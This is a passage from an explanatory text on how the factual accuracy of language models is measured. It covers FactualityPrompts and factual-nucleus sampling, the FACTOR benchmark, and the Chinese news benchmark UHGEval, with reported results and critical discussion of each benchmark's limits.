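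With an entailment ratio of 11.8 per cent, some of the other 88 per cent of continuations may still be true, because a sentence fails if it contains even one detail that the selected evidence lacks. Massarelli's group ran their checker on real Wikipedia text. Doing the same here would show how high the ratio can go, but Lee and colleagues scored real articles only for diversity of wording.

### What a false prefix does

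False prefixes made the scores worse at every model size. With nucleus sampling, they raised named-entity error from 63.69 to 67.71 per cent for the smallest model and from 33.30 to 40.49 per cent for the largest, so the gap between true and false prefixes grew from about 4 points to 7. Lee and colleagues suggest that larger models understand the prefix better and so imitate its falsehood more closely. The trend is less clear under greedy decoding, where the gap varied between 4 and 7 points and did not rise steadily until the largest model.

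The *Modern Family* prefix is an example of this imitation. With greedy decoding, the 530-billion-parameter model wrote that the show was the first Dutch series produced in high definition, then named a Dutch production company and a Dutch screenwriter. All of this is false, but a text that begins by calling the show Dutch will probably go on to give Dutch details.

The score for false prefixes therefore combines the facts a model has learned with how readily it contradicts the opening. A model might have learned that the show is American and still write fiction consistent with the prefix. The text is inaccurate either way, but the remedy may differ, since learning more facts would not necessarily help a model that has already learned the answer and follows the prefix anyway.

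### Greedy decoding and repetition

Greedy decoding beat nucleus sampling on both factuality scores at every model size. For the largest model and true prefixes, it lowered named-entity error from 33.30 to 20.85 per cent and almost tripled the entailment ratio. The earlier study found no such advantage in precision, but it compared greedy decoding with a much less random form of sampling.

The drawback of greedy decoding was repetition, which Lee and colleagues measured by looking for repeated text at the end of each continuation. Greedy decoding scored 59.06 per cent for the smallest model and 15.88 per cent for the largest, while nucleus sampling stayed below 0.6 per cent throughout. After a prefix about symptoms of lung cancer, greedy decoding repeated the same estimate of yearly diagnoses over and over.

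Lee and colleagues also measured diversity by generating ten continuations per prefix and dividing the number of distinct four-word sequences by the total length. The largest model scored 0.90 with nucleus sampling and 0.08 with greedy decoding. The comparison is harsh on greedy decoding, which always produces the same text from the same prefix. Ten identical continuations can't score above about 0.1, even if the text never repeats a phrase.

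Some of greedy decoding's lead on factuality may come from restating the prefix. After "San Francisco is the location of a bridge", the largest model wrote, "The bridge is located in San Francisco." The only name in that sentence is on the page, and an article that mentions the Golden Gate Bridge would imply the sentence. The code checks only the first sentence, so the endless copies that followed would not affect either factuality score. Restating the prefix also helped in Massarelli's test, where beam search copied the Princess Margaret prefix.

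Greedy decoding still produced errors, and Lee and colleagues describe two common types. In a *named-entity mix-up*, the model replaces a name with a similar one. For example, it attributed the novel behind the film *The Best of Me* to Gayle Forman instead of Nicholas Sparks. Both write popular fiction, so their names appear in similar contexts. A *fabricated fact* has no such obvious source. One example is the claim that the actor Samuel Witwer's father is a Lutheran minister. Reducing randomness cannot remove these errors, because the model gives the wrong word the highest probability.

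### Factual-nucleus sampling

Lee and colleagues wanted most of the accuracy of greedy decoding without the loops. They reasoned that random choices do less harm at the start of a sentence than near the end. "Samuel Witwer's father is" could still lead to a true sentence, and the error comes only with the words that follow. Their method, *factual-nucleus sampling*, starts each sentence with a high value of p and lowers it with every token:

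pₜ = max(ω, p × λᵗ⁻¹)

Here t is the token's position in the sentence, λ is the rate of decay, and ω is a floor below which the threshold cannot fall. With p = 0.9, λ = 0.9 and ω = 0.3, the values are:

| Token in the sentence | 1 | 2 | 3 | 5 | 8 | 11 | 12 and later |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Threshold | 0.90 | 0.81 | 0.73 | 0.59 | 0.43 | 0.31 | 0.30 |

The formula would give 0.28 at the twelfth token, so the floor applies instead. After a full stop, the threshold returns to 0.9. In the earlier example of Bulger's arrest, the year would be roughly the seventh token, where the threshold is 0.48. The correct answer has a probability of 0.6, so it would be the only token left in the pool instead of one of three.

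Lee and colleagues added the parts one at a time to a model with 1.3 billion parameters. These are the results for true prefixes:

| Decoding rule | Named-entity error (%) | Entailment ratio (%) | Diversity | Repetition (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nucleus sampling, p = 0.9 | 52.4 | 2.9 | 0.88 | 0.2 |
| With decay | 41.1 | 10.8 | 0.43 | 30.7 |
| With decay and reset | 41.5 | 10.3 | 0.52 | 10.3 |
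| With decay, reset and floor | 42.1 | 10.1 | 0.55 | 7.1 |
| Greedy decoding | 39.9 | 12.9 | 0.05 | 33.1 |

The decay provides nearly all of the gain in accuracy but makes the text repetitive again, because without a reset the threshold soon falls so low that decoding is almost greedy. Resetting the threshold at each new sentence cuts repetition by two thirds. The floor at 0.3 has a smaller effect. Raising the floor to 0.7 reduced repetition to 1.2 per cent, but named-entity error rose to 46.2 per cent and the entailment ratio fell to 5.0.

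The full method also lowered perplexity from 10.9 to 3.8, which Lee and colleagues took as a sign that fluency had not suffered. However, greedy decoding, which produced repetitive loops, had an even lower perplexity of 1.9.

Nucleus sampling with a lower fixed threshold is a fairer comparison than p = 0.9, because it also reduces randomness. Lee and colleagues tried thresholds down to 0.3 and found that their method had lower named-entity error at the same diversity. Chang and colleagues tested the method on Pythia, an openly available model, and found an advantage over ordinary nucleus sampling only where diversity was low. They also warned that the assumption about sentence endings may fail in some languages or in computer code. It can fail in English too, when a sentence opens with a date. If a sentence begins "In 1961", the year is the second token, where the threshold is still 0.81.

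### Training with page titles

Lee and colleagues also tried to improve the model's factual accuracy through further training. Simply training the 1.3-billion-parameter model further on Wikipedia hardly helped. With ordinary nucleus sampling, its named-entity error was 52.4 per cent before the extra training and 52.5 per cent after.

They blamed part of this on how developers cut long articles into chunks for training. A chunk may begin mid-article with a sentence such as "He was the first African-American president of the United States." If the name is in another chunk, nothing identifies "he," and the model may link the fact to the wrong person.

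Their remedy was the *topic prefix*, which puts the page title before every sentence:

Barack Obama ==> He was the first African-American president of the United States.

Every sentence now carries its subject with it. (This prefix is part of the training text and has nothing to do with the prefix in the test.)

The second change was a *sentence-completion loss*. In ordinary training, the model learns from its prediction of every token, and the loss adds up all the errors. Lee and colleagues counted only errors from a chosen point t in each sentence onwards:

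Loss = − Σ log P(xᵢ | x₁ … xᵢ₋₁), for i ≥ t

The model still reads the first part of the sentence, but its predictions there do not affect training. This is meant to concentrate learning on the later part, where factual errors tend to appear, as with the Lutheran minister. The paper tests placing t halfway through the sentence, at a random point in its middle half, and at its main grammatical word. It recommends the halfway point, which is simple and did about as well as the others.

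The 1.3-billion-parameter model gave these results with factual-nucleus sampling and true prefixes, in per cent:

| Further training | Named-entity error | Entailment ratio | Repetition |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 42.1 | 10.1 | 7.1 |
| Wikipedia | 42.7 | 7.1 | 7.2 |
| Wikipedia with topic prefix | 27.6 | 8.7 | 8.0 |
| Topic prefix and sentence-completion loss | 23.6 | 17.4 | 14.4 |

The topic prefix greatly reduced named-entity error but left the entailment ratio slightly below that of the original model. Adding the sentence-completion loss doubled the entailment ratio but also nearly doubled repetition. The loss did not help without the topic prefix. In a smaller experiment on 3,000 true prefixes, a model trained with the new loss alone did about as well as one trained on Wikipedia in the ordinary way.

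### Did training teach facts?

Lee and colleagues then applied both changes to the 530-billion-parameter model. These are its scores in per cent:

| Model and decoding rule | Named-entity error, true prefixes | Entailment ratio, true prefixes | Named-entity error, false prefixes | Entailment ratio, false prefixes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original, nucleus | 33.30 | 11.80 | 40.49 | 7.25 |
| Original, greedy | 20.85 | 31.94 | 27.95 | 19.91 |
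| Improved, nucleus | 18.3 | 19.3 | 21.7 | 13.7 |
| Improved, factual-nucleus | 14.5 | 25.5 | 17.7 | 20.0 |

The paper's main result is the drop in named-entity error from 33.3 to 14.5 per cent. Most of the drop came from the training, which lowered the error to 18.3 per cent with the decoding rule unchanged. The improvement was smaller relative to the original model under greedy decoding. On true prefixes, the improved model had a lower named-entity error than that baseline (14.5 per cent against 20.85) but also a lower entailment ratio (25.5 per cent against 31.94). On false prefixes, its named-entity error was again lower, and the entailment ratios were practically equal.

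One possible reason for this disagreement is that the improved model wrote more detailed sentences. After a prefix about Michael Jordan, it listed his awards and titles. Every item may be on his page, which would give little or no named-entity error, but the few words of evidence given to the entailment model would need to support them all. Greedy decoding often produced short, general sentences that a single line of Wikipedia could support. The lower entailment ratio therefore doesn't prove that the improved model made more false statements.

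Another possibility is that the training mainly taught the model to stay close to the page. The topic prefix pairs a page's title with the names on that page thousands of times. Named-entity error measures whether the names in a continuation appear on one particular page, so the training very closely resembles the test. The training corpus was Wikipedia itself and presumably included the pages that supplied the evidence.

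The sample texts suggest that staying on the subject accounts for some of the improvement. Given a prefix about Jordan and the "Dream Team", the original model with nucleus sampling wrote about Mickey Mouse, Sophia Loren and the branding of churches. Its statement that Loren was an actress from Italy is true, but her name is unlikely to be on Jordan's page and would count as an error if checked. The improved model wrote about Jordan at the 1992 Olympics. This continuation is better, but a drop in named-entity error of this kind would not show that the model had learned new facts about him.

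The improved model also put familiar names into false statements. After the prefix about a bridge in San Francisco, it listed Marin and Contra Costa among the islands in the bay, although both are mainland counties. An article about San Francisco could easily mention every place on the list, in which case the named-entity error would be zero.

Some evidence suggests that the model learned more than which names belong together. The sentence-completion loss doubled the entailment ratio of the 1.3-billion-parameter model, and a continuation generally can't pass the entailment test just by containing the right names. In the largest model, the combined training raised the ratio from 11.8 to 19.3 per cent under the same nucleus sampling. But part of that rise could come from closer imitation of Wikipedia's wording, which also raised scores in Massarelli's test.

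Human labels could help separate these explanations. Annotators would take only continuations in which every name is on the page, and find the share that make false statements for the original model and for the improved one. If the improved model had learned more facts, its share should be lower. Lee and colleagues used their human labels only to test the two scores, so their results don't settle which explanation is right.

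## Choosing between the true next sentence and altered versions: FACTOR

FactualityPrompts tests whichever facts the model generates. FACTOR (Factual Assessment via Corpus TransfORmation) instead sets the facts in advance and tests whether the model assigns a higher probability to an article's true next sentence than to three false versions of it. Dor Muhlgay and colleagues at AI21 Labs introduced the method in *Generating Benchmarks for Factuality Evaluation of Language Models*, released in 2023 and published at a language-processing conference in 2024.

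### The case against free writing

Muhlgay and colleagues object that free writing tests only the facts a model is likely to mention. These are mostly common facts, because a model tends to write text to which it assigns high probability. A model could write five accurate sentences about the Eiffel Tower, but its score would not measure its accuracy on the rarer facts in, say, a medical or legal corpus.

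Leaving out rare facts probably inflates the model's score. According to *Large Language Models Struggle to Learn Long-Tail Knowledge* (2022), models that answer from memory do better on questions with more relevant documents in their training data.

FACTOR is also easier to run many times. A free-writing test requires new fact-checking for every text from every model. With FACTOR, nearly all the work goes into building the items, and scoring another model afterwards takes little effort. The decoding rule, which greatly affected scores in earlier tests, doesn't affect FACTOR scores because the model writes nothing.

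### Building an item

Muhlgay and colleagues built the items automatically in four steps:

1. They picked one sentence from each document, skipping headlines and sentences of fewer than ten words. All the text before the sentence became the prefix.
2. InstructGPT, an OpenAI model trained to follow instructions, wrote false versions of the sentence. The prompt told it to state each planned change first and then write out the altered sentence in full, which encouraged small edits.
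3. Two filters removed unsuitable versions. An entailment model kept a version only if it gave a probability above 0.6 that the version contradicted the original. GPT-2 Small then removed versions that it found much less probable than the original, as a check on fluency.
4. From the versions that were left, the researchers selected three, with different types of error where possible.

The error types come from FRANK, an earlier scheme for classifying mistakes in machine-written summaries. The paper illustrates them with an article about a judge called Donne. The prefix says that he became the first Queen's Representative to the Cook Islands in 1982. The original next sentence is "After completing his term, he became Chief Justice of Nauru and Tuvalu in 1985." Each of these edits makes it false:

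| Error type | What is wrong | Edit |
|---|---|---|
| Entity | who or what is involved | "Chief Justice of Nauru and Tuvalu" becomes "the Queen's Representative to the Cook Islands" |
| Predicate | what happened | "became" becomes "declined the position of" |
| Circumstance | the time, place or manner | "1985" becomes "1987" |
| Coreference | whom a pronoun refers to | "his" and "he" become "her" and "she" |
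| Link | the order or cause of events | "After" becomes "Before" |

The edits need to be small, since otherwise a model might pick out the true sentence by its style. A false version should also be internally consistent. Muhlgay and colleagues give the example of a couple who married in 2010 and divorced in 2017. Moving the divorce to 2009 makes the sentence false, but a reader can reject it without knowing anything about the couple.

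Some sentences don't allow every type of error. A sentence without a pronoun can't have a coreference error, for instance, so simple language tools check what each sentence contains before InstructGPT receives the prompt. In a trial, the filtering threshold of 0.6 rejected 87.5 per cent of coreference errors, so the researchers lowered it to 0.3 for this type alone.

### Scoring an item

For a prefix t and a candidate sentence c, the model's choice is the candidate with the highest average log-probability per token:

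choice = argmax over c of log P(c | t) / |c|

Here |c| is the number of tokens in the candidate. *FACTOR accuracy* is the share of items on which the model selects the original sentence. Random guessing would score 25 per cent.

These invented numbers show how one item might turn out:

| Candidate | Tokens | Total log-probability | Average per token |
|---|---|---|---|
| became Chief Justice in 1985 (true) | 18 | −36.0 | −2.00 |
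| became Chief Justice in 1987 | 18 | −37.8 | −2.10 |
| declined the position of Chief Justice | 21 | −48.3 | −2.30 |
| became the Queen's Representative | 20 | −38.0 | −1.90 |

The true sentence has the highest total, and the model assigns it about seven times the probability of the last candidate. But the last candidate has the highest per-token average, so the model fails the item. That candidate's two extra tokens repeat a title from the prefix, which makes them easy to predict and raises its average.

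Every extra token lowers the total, so without dividing by length, a short false sentence would have an advantage over a longer true one. Reversals like the one above are probably uncommon, because most edits hardly change the length.

When two candidates have the same length, everything before the edit cancels out. The true sentence and the 1987 version are identical up to the year, so the comparison depends on whether the model assigns a higher probability to "1985" or "1987" at that point. This makes FACTOR much more precise than a score for a whole paragraph.

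### Three datasets

Muhlgay and colleagues applied the method to Wikipedia, news and expert answers. They then checked 954 altered sentences by hand, from 318 items. The last three columns give the percentage of altered sentences that passed each check:

| Dataset | Items | Source | False | Fluent | Self-consistent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wiki-FACTOR | 2,994 | Wikipedia articles held out of The Pile, a large training corpus | 97.6 | 94.0 | 87.4 |
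| News-FACTOR | 1,036 | Reuters articles from 2021 onwards | 98.3 | 97.0 | 87.3 |
| Expert-FACTOR | 236 | Questions and long answers from specialists in fields such as medicine and law | 97.5 | 96.7 | 83.8 |

Nearly all the altered sentences are false, but each item has three of them, so if the exceptions are spread evenly, about 7 per cent of the Wikipedia items contain one that isn't false. Even a model with complete factual knowledge could lose points on those items.

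Self-consistency is the weakest property. By the same reasoning, about a third of the Wikipedia items have at least one version that a model could reject because it doesn't make sense. But a model that rejected all such versions and guessed among the rest would score only about 29 per cent instead of 25.

Entity errors account for 43 per cent of the altered sentences from Wikipedia and 48 per cent of those from news, while coreference and link errors together make up less than 8 per cent in every dataset. FACTOR therefore mainly tests names, actions and dates, and does little to test whether a model gets the order or cause of events right.

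### Larger models scored higher

The researchers tested 17 openly available models from the GPT-2, GPT-Neo and OPT families, with 110 million to 66 billion parameters. Larger models generally scored higher within each family. The best scores were 58.0 per cent on Wikipedia (GPT-NeoX-20B), 68.1 per cent on news (OPT-66B) and 55.9 per cent on the expert items (OPT-30B).

OPT-30B outscored the larger OPT-66B on the expert items, but this is weak evidence of a real difference because, with only 236 items, each score has a margin of error of about ±6 points. The margin is about ±3 points for news and ±2 for Wikipedia, so those two datasets are better for comparing models.

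None of the models had trained on the documents behind the items. The Wikipedia articles came from a part of The Pile set aside for testing, and the other texts were newer than the models' training data. Models still scored far above the chance level of 25 per cent. Muhlgay and colleagues suggest that this is because some facts also appear in other documents, since Wikipedia articles overlap a great deal, and others follow from the prefix.

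### Clues in the prefix

All 17 models scored higher on news than on Wikipedia. Muhlgay and colleagues think this is because a news story covers a specific event, which makes the prefix more helpful. They left a proper analysis for future work.

For example, an invented story might open with a strike at a car factory in Valencia, followed by a sentence that begins "The Valencia factory employs". If the false version says "The Madrid factory", the model can reject it simply because the prefix has been about Valencia. It can do this without information about the car industry or the strike, which took place after its training data ended.

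Some Wikipedia items have the same weakness. In the entity-error version of the Donne example, Donne becomes the Queen's Representative after finishing his term in that same post. A careful reader could rule this out without having heard of him.

Using the prefix in this way is useful for a model that writes articles, since a text that contradicts itself is inaccurate. But a high score on such items doesn't show that the model has stored the fact. A model might do well on News-FACTOR by drawing on the prefix and still make serious errors when the prefix is short.

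### Preferring what sounds normal

A model can also score the true sentence higher because the false versions sound odd. Encyclopedias record posts people held much more often than posts they turned down, so a model with no information about Donne would probably still score "became" above "declined the position of".

The instructions given to InstructGPT may have led it to make some odd edits. An example in the prompt for entity errors changes "the known band" to "the unfamiliar band" in a sentence about the Pet Shop Boys. The edited sentence is false, but few writers would introduce a band that way.

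The fluency filter gives only limited protection. It accepts a version if its average log-probability per token under GPT-2 Small is no more than 0.2 below the original's. Over a 25-token sentence, this difference can add up to 5, so a false version can be almost 150 times less probable than the original and still pass.

Researchers have found a similar problem in HellaSwag, a benchmark of common-sense reasoning in which a model picks one of four endings to a short text. *HellaSwag* (2019) had checked an earlier benchmark for this problem by training and testing a model on the endings alone. *Who Benchmarks the Benchmarks?* (2025) later removed the context from HellaSwag itself. Every model still scored well above the 25 per cent expected by chance, and on average 68 per cent of the models' choices stayed the same. For about 18 per cent of the questions, all ten models chose the correct ending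 without the context.

This should be less of a problem for FACTOR, because its four candidates differ by only a few words. Hiding the prefix would also be a less conclusive test here, because a model could use real knowledge to recognise "The Eiffel Tower is in Paris" as true without any context.

A better control would replace Donne with an invented person throughout. A model that still ranked "became" above "declined the position of" would be relying on what usually happens in biographies. It should mostly stop ranking 1985 above 1987, since no fact about an invented judge supports either year. The drop in accuracy from real to invented items would give a rough estimate of how much stored knowledge contributes to the score.

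A sentence's probability is an imperfect guide to its truth. In *Truth in Contrast*, Srey, Lucas and colleagues (2026) used probability to rank true and false statements on six topics. In English, the true statement had the higher log-probability in about 72 per cent of random true-false pairs, compared with 50 per cent expected by chance. In Hindi, the figure was only 55 per cent. One reason is that common words and familiar phrasing raise a sentence's probability whether or not it is true.

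FACTOR avoids some of this distortion because its candidates share most of their words, but the edited words can still differ in how common they are. If an edit replaced "Tuvalu" with "France", the false version's score might rise simply because "France" appears in far more texts.

Srey and colleagues reduce the distortion in the opposite way. They keep the statement fixed and compare its probability after two introductions, one describing factual statements and the other non-factual ones:

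evidence = log P(statement | factual) − log P(statement | non-factual)

A common word raises both terms, so much of its effect cancels out. This improved the English figure from about 72 to 78 per cent. The gain suggests that word frequency and phrasing interfere with raw probability, but the remaining errors show that probability is still not a reliable test of truth after much of their influence is removed.

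### Adding retrieved passages

Muhlgay and colleagues also tested whether access to documents raises FACTOR accuracy. Their system searched Wikipedia every eight tokens, using the last 32 tokens of the text as the query, and placed the document it found in front of the model's input. They removed the test articles from the search collection so the system could not look up the original sentence.

Retrieval consistently improved the scores of GPT-Neo and OPT models on Wiki-FACTOR. Any useful passage had to come from another article, such as a page about the courts of Nauru that mentioned Donne. *Large Language Models Struggle to Learn Long-Tail Knowledge* found that retrieval helped GPT-Neo most on questions about rare facts. FACTOR is meant to cover such facts better than free writing does.

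The relative gains were smaller than the perplexity improvements earlier work had reported for the same retrieval method. The comparison is loose because the two results come from different Wikipedia texts, but a difference in this direction makes sense. A passage on the right subject makes many names and phrases easier to predict, even if it doesn't contain the fact that separates the true sentence from the false ones.

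### Perplexity gives a different ranking

Before FACTOR, researchers often used perplexity to judge whether retrieval or some other change had improved a model. Muhlgay and colleagues measured it on 300 of the Wikipedia articles behind the benchmark. Models with lower perplexity usually had higher FACTOR accuracy, but there were exceptions:

| Model | Perplexity (lower is better) | Wiki-FACTOR accuracy (%) |
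|---|---|---|
| GPT-Neo-2.7B | 9.0 | 46.3 |
| OPT-2.7B | 10.1 | 46.6 |
| GPT-J-6B | 7.4 | 53.5 |
| OPT-66B | 7.6 | 57.7 |

The first two models differ by only about nine correct items out of 2,994, so they are effectively tied. The second pair is a stronger case because GPT-J-6B predicts the text slightly better, yet OPT-66B picks the true sentence on about 126 more items.

The two measures can disagree because perplexity gives every token the same weight. In the Donne sentence, "of" and "and" count as much as "Nauru". A model that got slightly better at predicting commas and common words would lower its perplexity without learning any new facts.

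### Does recognising a fact mean writing it?

Muhlgay and colleagues had GPT-J-6B and OPT-66B continue Wikipedia texts to find out which measure better predicts free writing. They gave each model the prefix plus the start of the next sentence, up to where the true and false versions first differ. For the predicate error in the Donne example, the model would continue from "After completing his term, he".

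The researchers called a pair *right* if the model had given the true sentence a higher average log-probability than one particular false version, and *wrong* if it had not. For each model, they took 100 pairs from each group and generated three continuations per pair, for a total of 1,200 continuations.

They discarded 14.5 per cent of the samples because of faults such as garbled text or an original sentence that was itself false. They labelled the rest by hand as true, false or neutral about the fact in question, where neutral means that the text did not address it. The last column leaves out the neutral texts and gives the share of the others that were true. All figures are percentages:

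| Model | Pairs | Neutral | True | False | True among non-neutral |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-J-6B | right | 62.4 | 11.3 | 26.3 | 30.0 |
| GPT-J-6B | wrong | 48.8 | 5.4 | 45.8 | 10.5 |
| GPT-J-6B | weighted average | 59.5 | 10.0 | 30.5 | 24.8 |
| OPT-66B | right | 54.1 | 21.4 | 24.5 | 46.6 |
| OPT-66B | wrong | 55.1 | 2.1 | 42.8 | 4.6 |
| OPT-66B | weighted average | 54.3 | 17.7 | 28.4 | 38.8 |

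OPT-66B wrote the truth 38.8 per cent of the time, against 24.8 per cent for the other model. This matches the models' ranking by FACTOR but not by perplexity. Both models were also much less accurate on the pairs they had got wrong in FACTOR than on those they had got right. These results are good evidence that comparing the probabilities a model gives to true and altered sentences is related to how accurately it writes.

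OPT-66B's wrong rankings predicted what it wrote much better than its correct ones did. When it had ranked a pair wrongly, it wrote the true fact only 4.6 per cent of the time, though that figure rests on only about five texts. When it had ranked the pair correctly, it still wrote more false statements than true ones, so a model that recognises a fact may get it wrong in its own writing.

This can happen because the item contains only a few of the errors a model could make. Suppose that after "Chief Justice of Nauru and Tuvalu in" a model gives "1986" a probability of 0.3, "1985" 0.2 and "1987" 0.1. The model passes the comparison with the 1987 version because it gives the true year, 1985, a higher probability. But greedy decoding would produce "1986", and sampling from all the tokens would produce "1985" only one time in five.

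More than half of the texts were neutral, even though the prompt led right up to the fact. Muhlgay and colleagues see this as a limitation of free writing, because most of the text gives no information about the fact they wanted to test. The neutral texts also point to a limit on what FACTOR can predict, because readers see only the facts a model states. A model that often omits facts it is likely to get wrong could mislead readers less than its FACTOR accuracy suggests.

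The averages of 24.8 and 38.8 per cent weight right and wrong pairs, whereas FACTOR accuracy counts whole items. To pass an item, a model has to prefer the true sentence to all three false versions. If it prefers the true sentence to only two of them, it fails the item but contributes two right pairs and one wrong one.

The published percentages imply that each model ranked about 80 per cent of pairs correctly, compared with 53.5 and 57.7 per cent of items. OPT-66B's lead in free writing came almost entirely from the pairs ranked correctly, where 46.6 per cent of its relevant statements were true, against 30.0 per cent for GPT-J-6B. A higher FACTOR accuracy does not directly explain why OPT-66B was better at writing facts that both models could recognise.

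The experiment also compares only two models, and OPT-66B has eleven times as many parameters as GPT-J-6B, so ranking them by size would have predicted the same winner. A stronger test would use several models of similar size that perplexity and FACTOR accuracy rank in different orders.

### Scores of newer open models

Later papers mostly use FACTOR to test forms of contrastive decoding, which usually add a few points. The baselines in these papers show how newer models do without it. Sakai, Kertkeidkachorn and Shirai (2026), in *Attention-Guided Layer Selection for Contrastive Decoding in Large Language Models*, give these for ten open models, in per cent:

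| Model | Wiki-FACTOR | News-FACTOR |
|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-7B | 58.3 | 58.2 |
| LLaMA-13B | 62.5 | 60.7 |
| LLaMA-33B | 68.3 | 62.5 |
| LLaMA-65B | 72.1 | 62.8 |
| Gemma-7B | 60.5 | 74.0 |
| Mistral-7B | 60.6 | 75.9 |
| LLaMA-3.1-8B | 63.9 | 75.6 |
| LLaMA-3.2-3B | 56.5 | 68.9 |
| Gemma-2-2B | 52.4 | 67.7 |
| Phi-2 (2.7 billion parameters) | 54.6 | 57.8 |

The first LLaMA models don't follow the original pattern, in which news was easier than Wikipedia for every model. At 65 billion parameters, LLaMA scored 9 points higher on Wikipedia than on news. *DoLa* (Chuang, Xie and colleagues, 2023) had reported nearly the same gap for the same model: 72.2 per cent on Wikipedia and 63.6 on news. The prefixes had not changed, so helpful prefixes can't fully explain the earlier result.

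The training text probably affects scores too. Mistral-7B and LLaMA-7B are about the same size and differ by only 2 points on Wikipedia, but Mistral leads by 18 points on news. Greater skill seems unlikely to explain a gap that is so much larger on news. One possible cause is that newer models have trained on the Reuters articles themselves.

Scores from different papers are hard to compare unless the researchers followed the same procedure. Sakai and colleagues used the same protocol as Chuang and colleagues, and the two groups' LLaMA baselines differ by at most 1.3 points. Li, You and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Hallucinations in Large Language Models Via Decoder Layer Skipping*, used different evaluation software and report 57.8 per cent on Wikipedia and 67.5 on news for LLaMA3-8B. These scores are 6 and 8 points below those Sakai's group report for LLaMA-3.1-8B, a closely related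 model. Some of the gap may reflect a real difference between the models, but it is larger than most of the gains these papers claim for their own methods.

The leading commercial models of 2026 appear to have no published FACTOR scores. One obstacle is that FACTOR needs the probability of every token in a sentence the tester supplies, and companies that sell access to a model often return only its answer, or probabilities for the tokens it generated. Tests of these models usually score answers instead. *The FACTS Leaderboard* (2025), for example, averages a model's accuracy over four benchmarks, which cover knowledge stored in the model, web search, the use of supplied documents and questions about images.

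Asking a commercial model to pick the true sentence from all four FACTOR options would be a different test, because the model could compare them, identify which detail had changed and reason about it before answering. FACTOR scores each sentence separately, so the model can't do any of this.

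## News and encyclopedia continuations labelled by people

FACTOR's false sentences are edits that a model wrote on request. A model may make different errors when it writes freely, so some researchers collect those errors and have people label them. The main example is *UHGEval* (Unconstrained Hallucination Generation Evaluation), a Chinese news benchmark that Liang, Song and colleagues released in 2023 and published the following year. They worked with staff from Xinhua, China's state news agency.

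Liang and colleagues object to benchmarks whose errors are introduced deliberately, because a model that spots such errors might still miss the ones that arise in ordinary writing. HaluEval, for instance, instructs a model to misunderstand a question, and HaDes alters words in correct text. The objection is plausible, but they did not test whether the two kinds of error differ and left that for future work.

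### Building UHGEval

The researchers collected Chinese news articles from January 2015 to January 2017, a period that the models' training data probably covered. They split each article into a prefix, which is the opening (about 103 characters on average), and a reference, which is the rest (about 630 characters). The first sentences of the reference are the original continuation. Models then continued the prefix, usually with a single sentence of about 46 characters.

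The researchers planned to have five Chinese models continue each opening: ChatGLM2-6B, Baichuan2-13B, Qwen-14B, InternLM-20B and Xinyu-7B. Early on, however, they ran five copies of Baichuan instead because it followed instructions best, so Baichuan generated 67 per cent of the final dataset.

From each set of five continuations, they kept the one most likely to read well and still contain an error. They used two scores for this. A reward model, which is a model trained to grade text, rated fluency. The other score was *keyword precision*. GPT-3.5 Turbo extracts the keywords from a continuation, and a program checks whether each one appears word for word in the reference:

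Keyword precision = keywords found in the reference / all keywords in the continuation

The ranking step takes the three most fluent continuations and keeps the one with the lowest keyword precision. Suppose an invented article opens with a museum in Porto unveiling a new wing. The rest of the article reads, "The wing cost 12 million euros and holds 300 paintings. Director Ana Lopes expects more visitors." Five models continue the opening:

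| Continuation | Fluency rank | Keywords found | Keyword precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| The wing cost 12 million euros and holds 300 paintings. | 1 | 3 of 3 | 100% |
| Director Ana Lopes expects 50,000 people in the first year. | 2 | 1 of 3 | 33% |
| The mayor cut the ribbon beside the river. | 3 | 0 of 3 | 0% |
| The wing wing holds 300 paintings paintings. | 4 | 2 of 2 | 100% |
| Tuesday of the the rooms 900. | 5 | 0 of 2 | 0% |

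The last two are excluded because they are garbled, and the sentence about the mayor is selected because none of its keywords is in the article. It may well be true, since mayors often open museums. Keyword precision measures only whether the article contains exactly the same words, so "twelve million euros" would also fail to match.

### GPT-4 labels first, then people check

GPT-4 then acted as an LLM judge. It compared each keyword with the original article, marked it as reasonable or unreasonable, and explained any objection. Annotators checked these verdicts one by one and kept only the continuations with a confirmed error. The number of texts fell at each stage:

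| Stage | Texts left |
|---|---|
| Articles collected | 737,766 |
| After filtering by length and type of news | 25,005 |
| Continuations chosen by ranking | 17,714 |
| GPT-4 finds at least one unreasonable keyword | 8,314 |
| Annotators confirm the error | 5,141 |

(An appendix gives the third figure as 17,503.)

Errors often involve a combination of words. In "The rainbow is black", for example, either "rainbow" or "black" could be the mistake. The annotators' rule was to mark the smallest set of words whose replacement would make the sentence correct. In a sentence that calls *Journey to the West* an American novel and one of China's Four Great Classics, only "American" needs a mark.

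The labels do not separate false statements from unsupported ones. One article reports that Jiangsu province has named its 100 favourite green foods. InternLM continued it by stating that Jiangsu is among the country's most developed provinces for green food production. GPT-4 marked "developed" as unreasonable because it found no factual evidence for the statement. Its explanation does not contradict the statement, so a three-way scheme would label the statement unverifiable instead of refuted.

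### Why UHGEval has no natural error rate

Every text in the final dataset contains an error, because the researchers removed the rest. These 5,141 texts are 29 per cent of the 17,714 candidates, but that is not the models' real error rate, because the researchers selected the candidates for being fluent and matching the article least.

A simple calculation shows how much this could matter. Suppose that 20 per cent of all continuations contain an error, that errors occur independently, and that the ranking always picks a faulty continuation if there is one among the three most fluent. The share of chosen continuations with an error would then be

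1 − (1 − 0.20)³ = 49 per cent,

more than twice the true rate. Keyword precision is a much weaker guide than this, so the real distortion is probably smaller.

Other steps lower the figure. If GPT-4 overlooked an error, the continuation was dropped before any annotator saw it. The annotators also removed texts for other reasons, such as repeating the opening or turning into a reading-comprehension exercise. The sizes of these opposing effects are unknown, so there is no reliable way to correct the 29 per cent.

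The share of faulty keywords also covers only continuations already known to contain an error. It ranges from 25 per cent in science and health stories to 31 per cent in stories full of numbers.

### Judging, choosing and writing

Liang and colleagues used the dataset to test eleven models in three ways:

- In the *judging* test, the model reads an opening and one continuation and decides whether the continuation is realistic. A second version asks about single keywords.
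- In the *choosing* test, the model sees the faulty continuation beside a correct one and picks the more accurate.
- In the *writing* test, the model continues the opening itself, and a program compares the result with the article.

The prompts included three solved examples with explanations. Correct and faulty cases were equally common in the first two tests, so guessing would score 50 per cent. These are the results, with the average length of the models' own continuations in the last column:

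| Model | Judging keywords (%) | Judging sentences (%) | Choosing (%) | Keyword precision in writing (%) | Length |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4-1106 | 69.48 | 57.38 | 60.35 | 30.94 | 44.8 |
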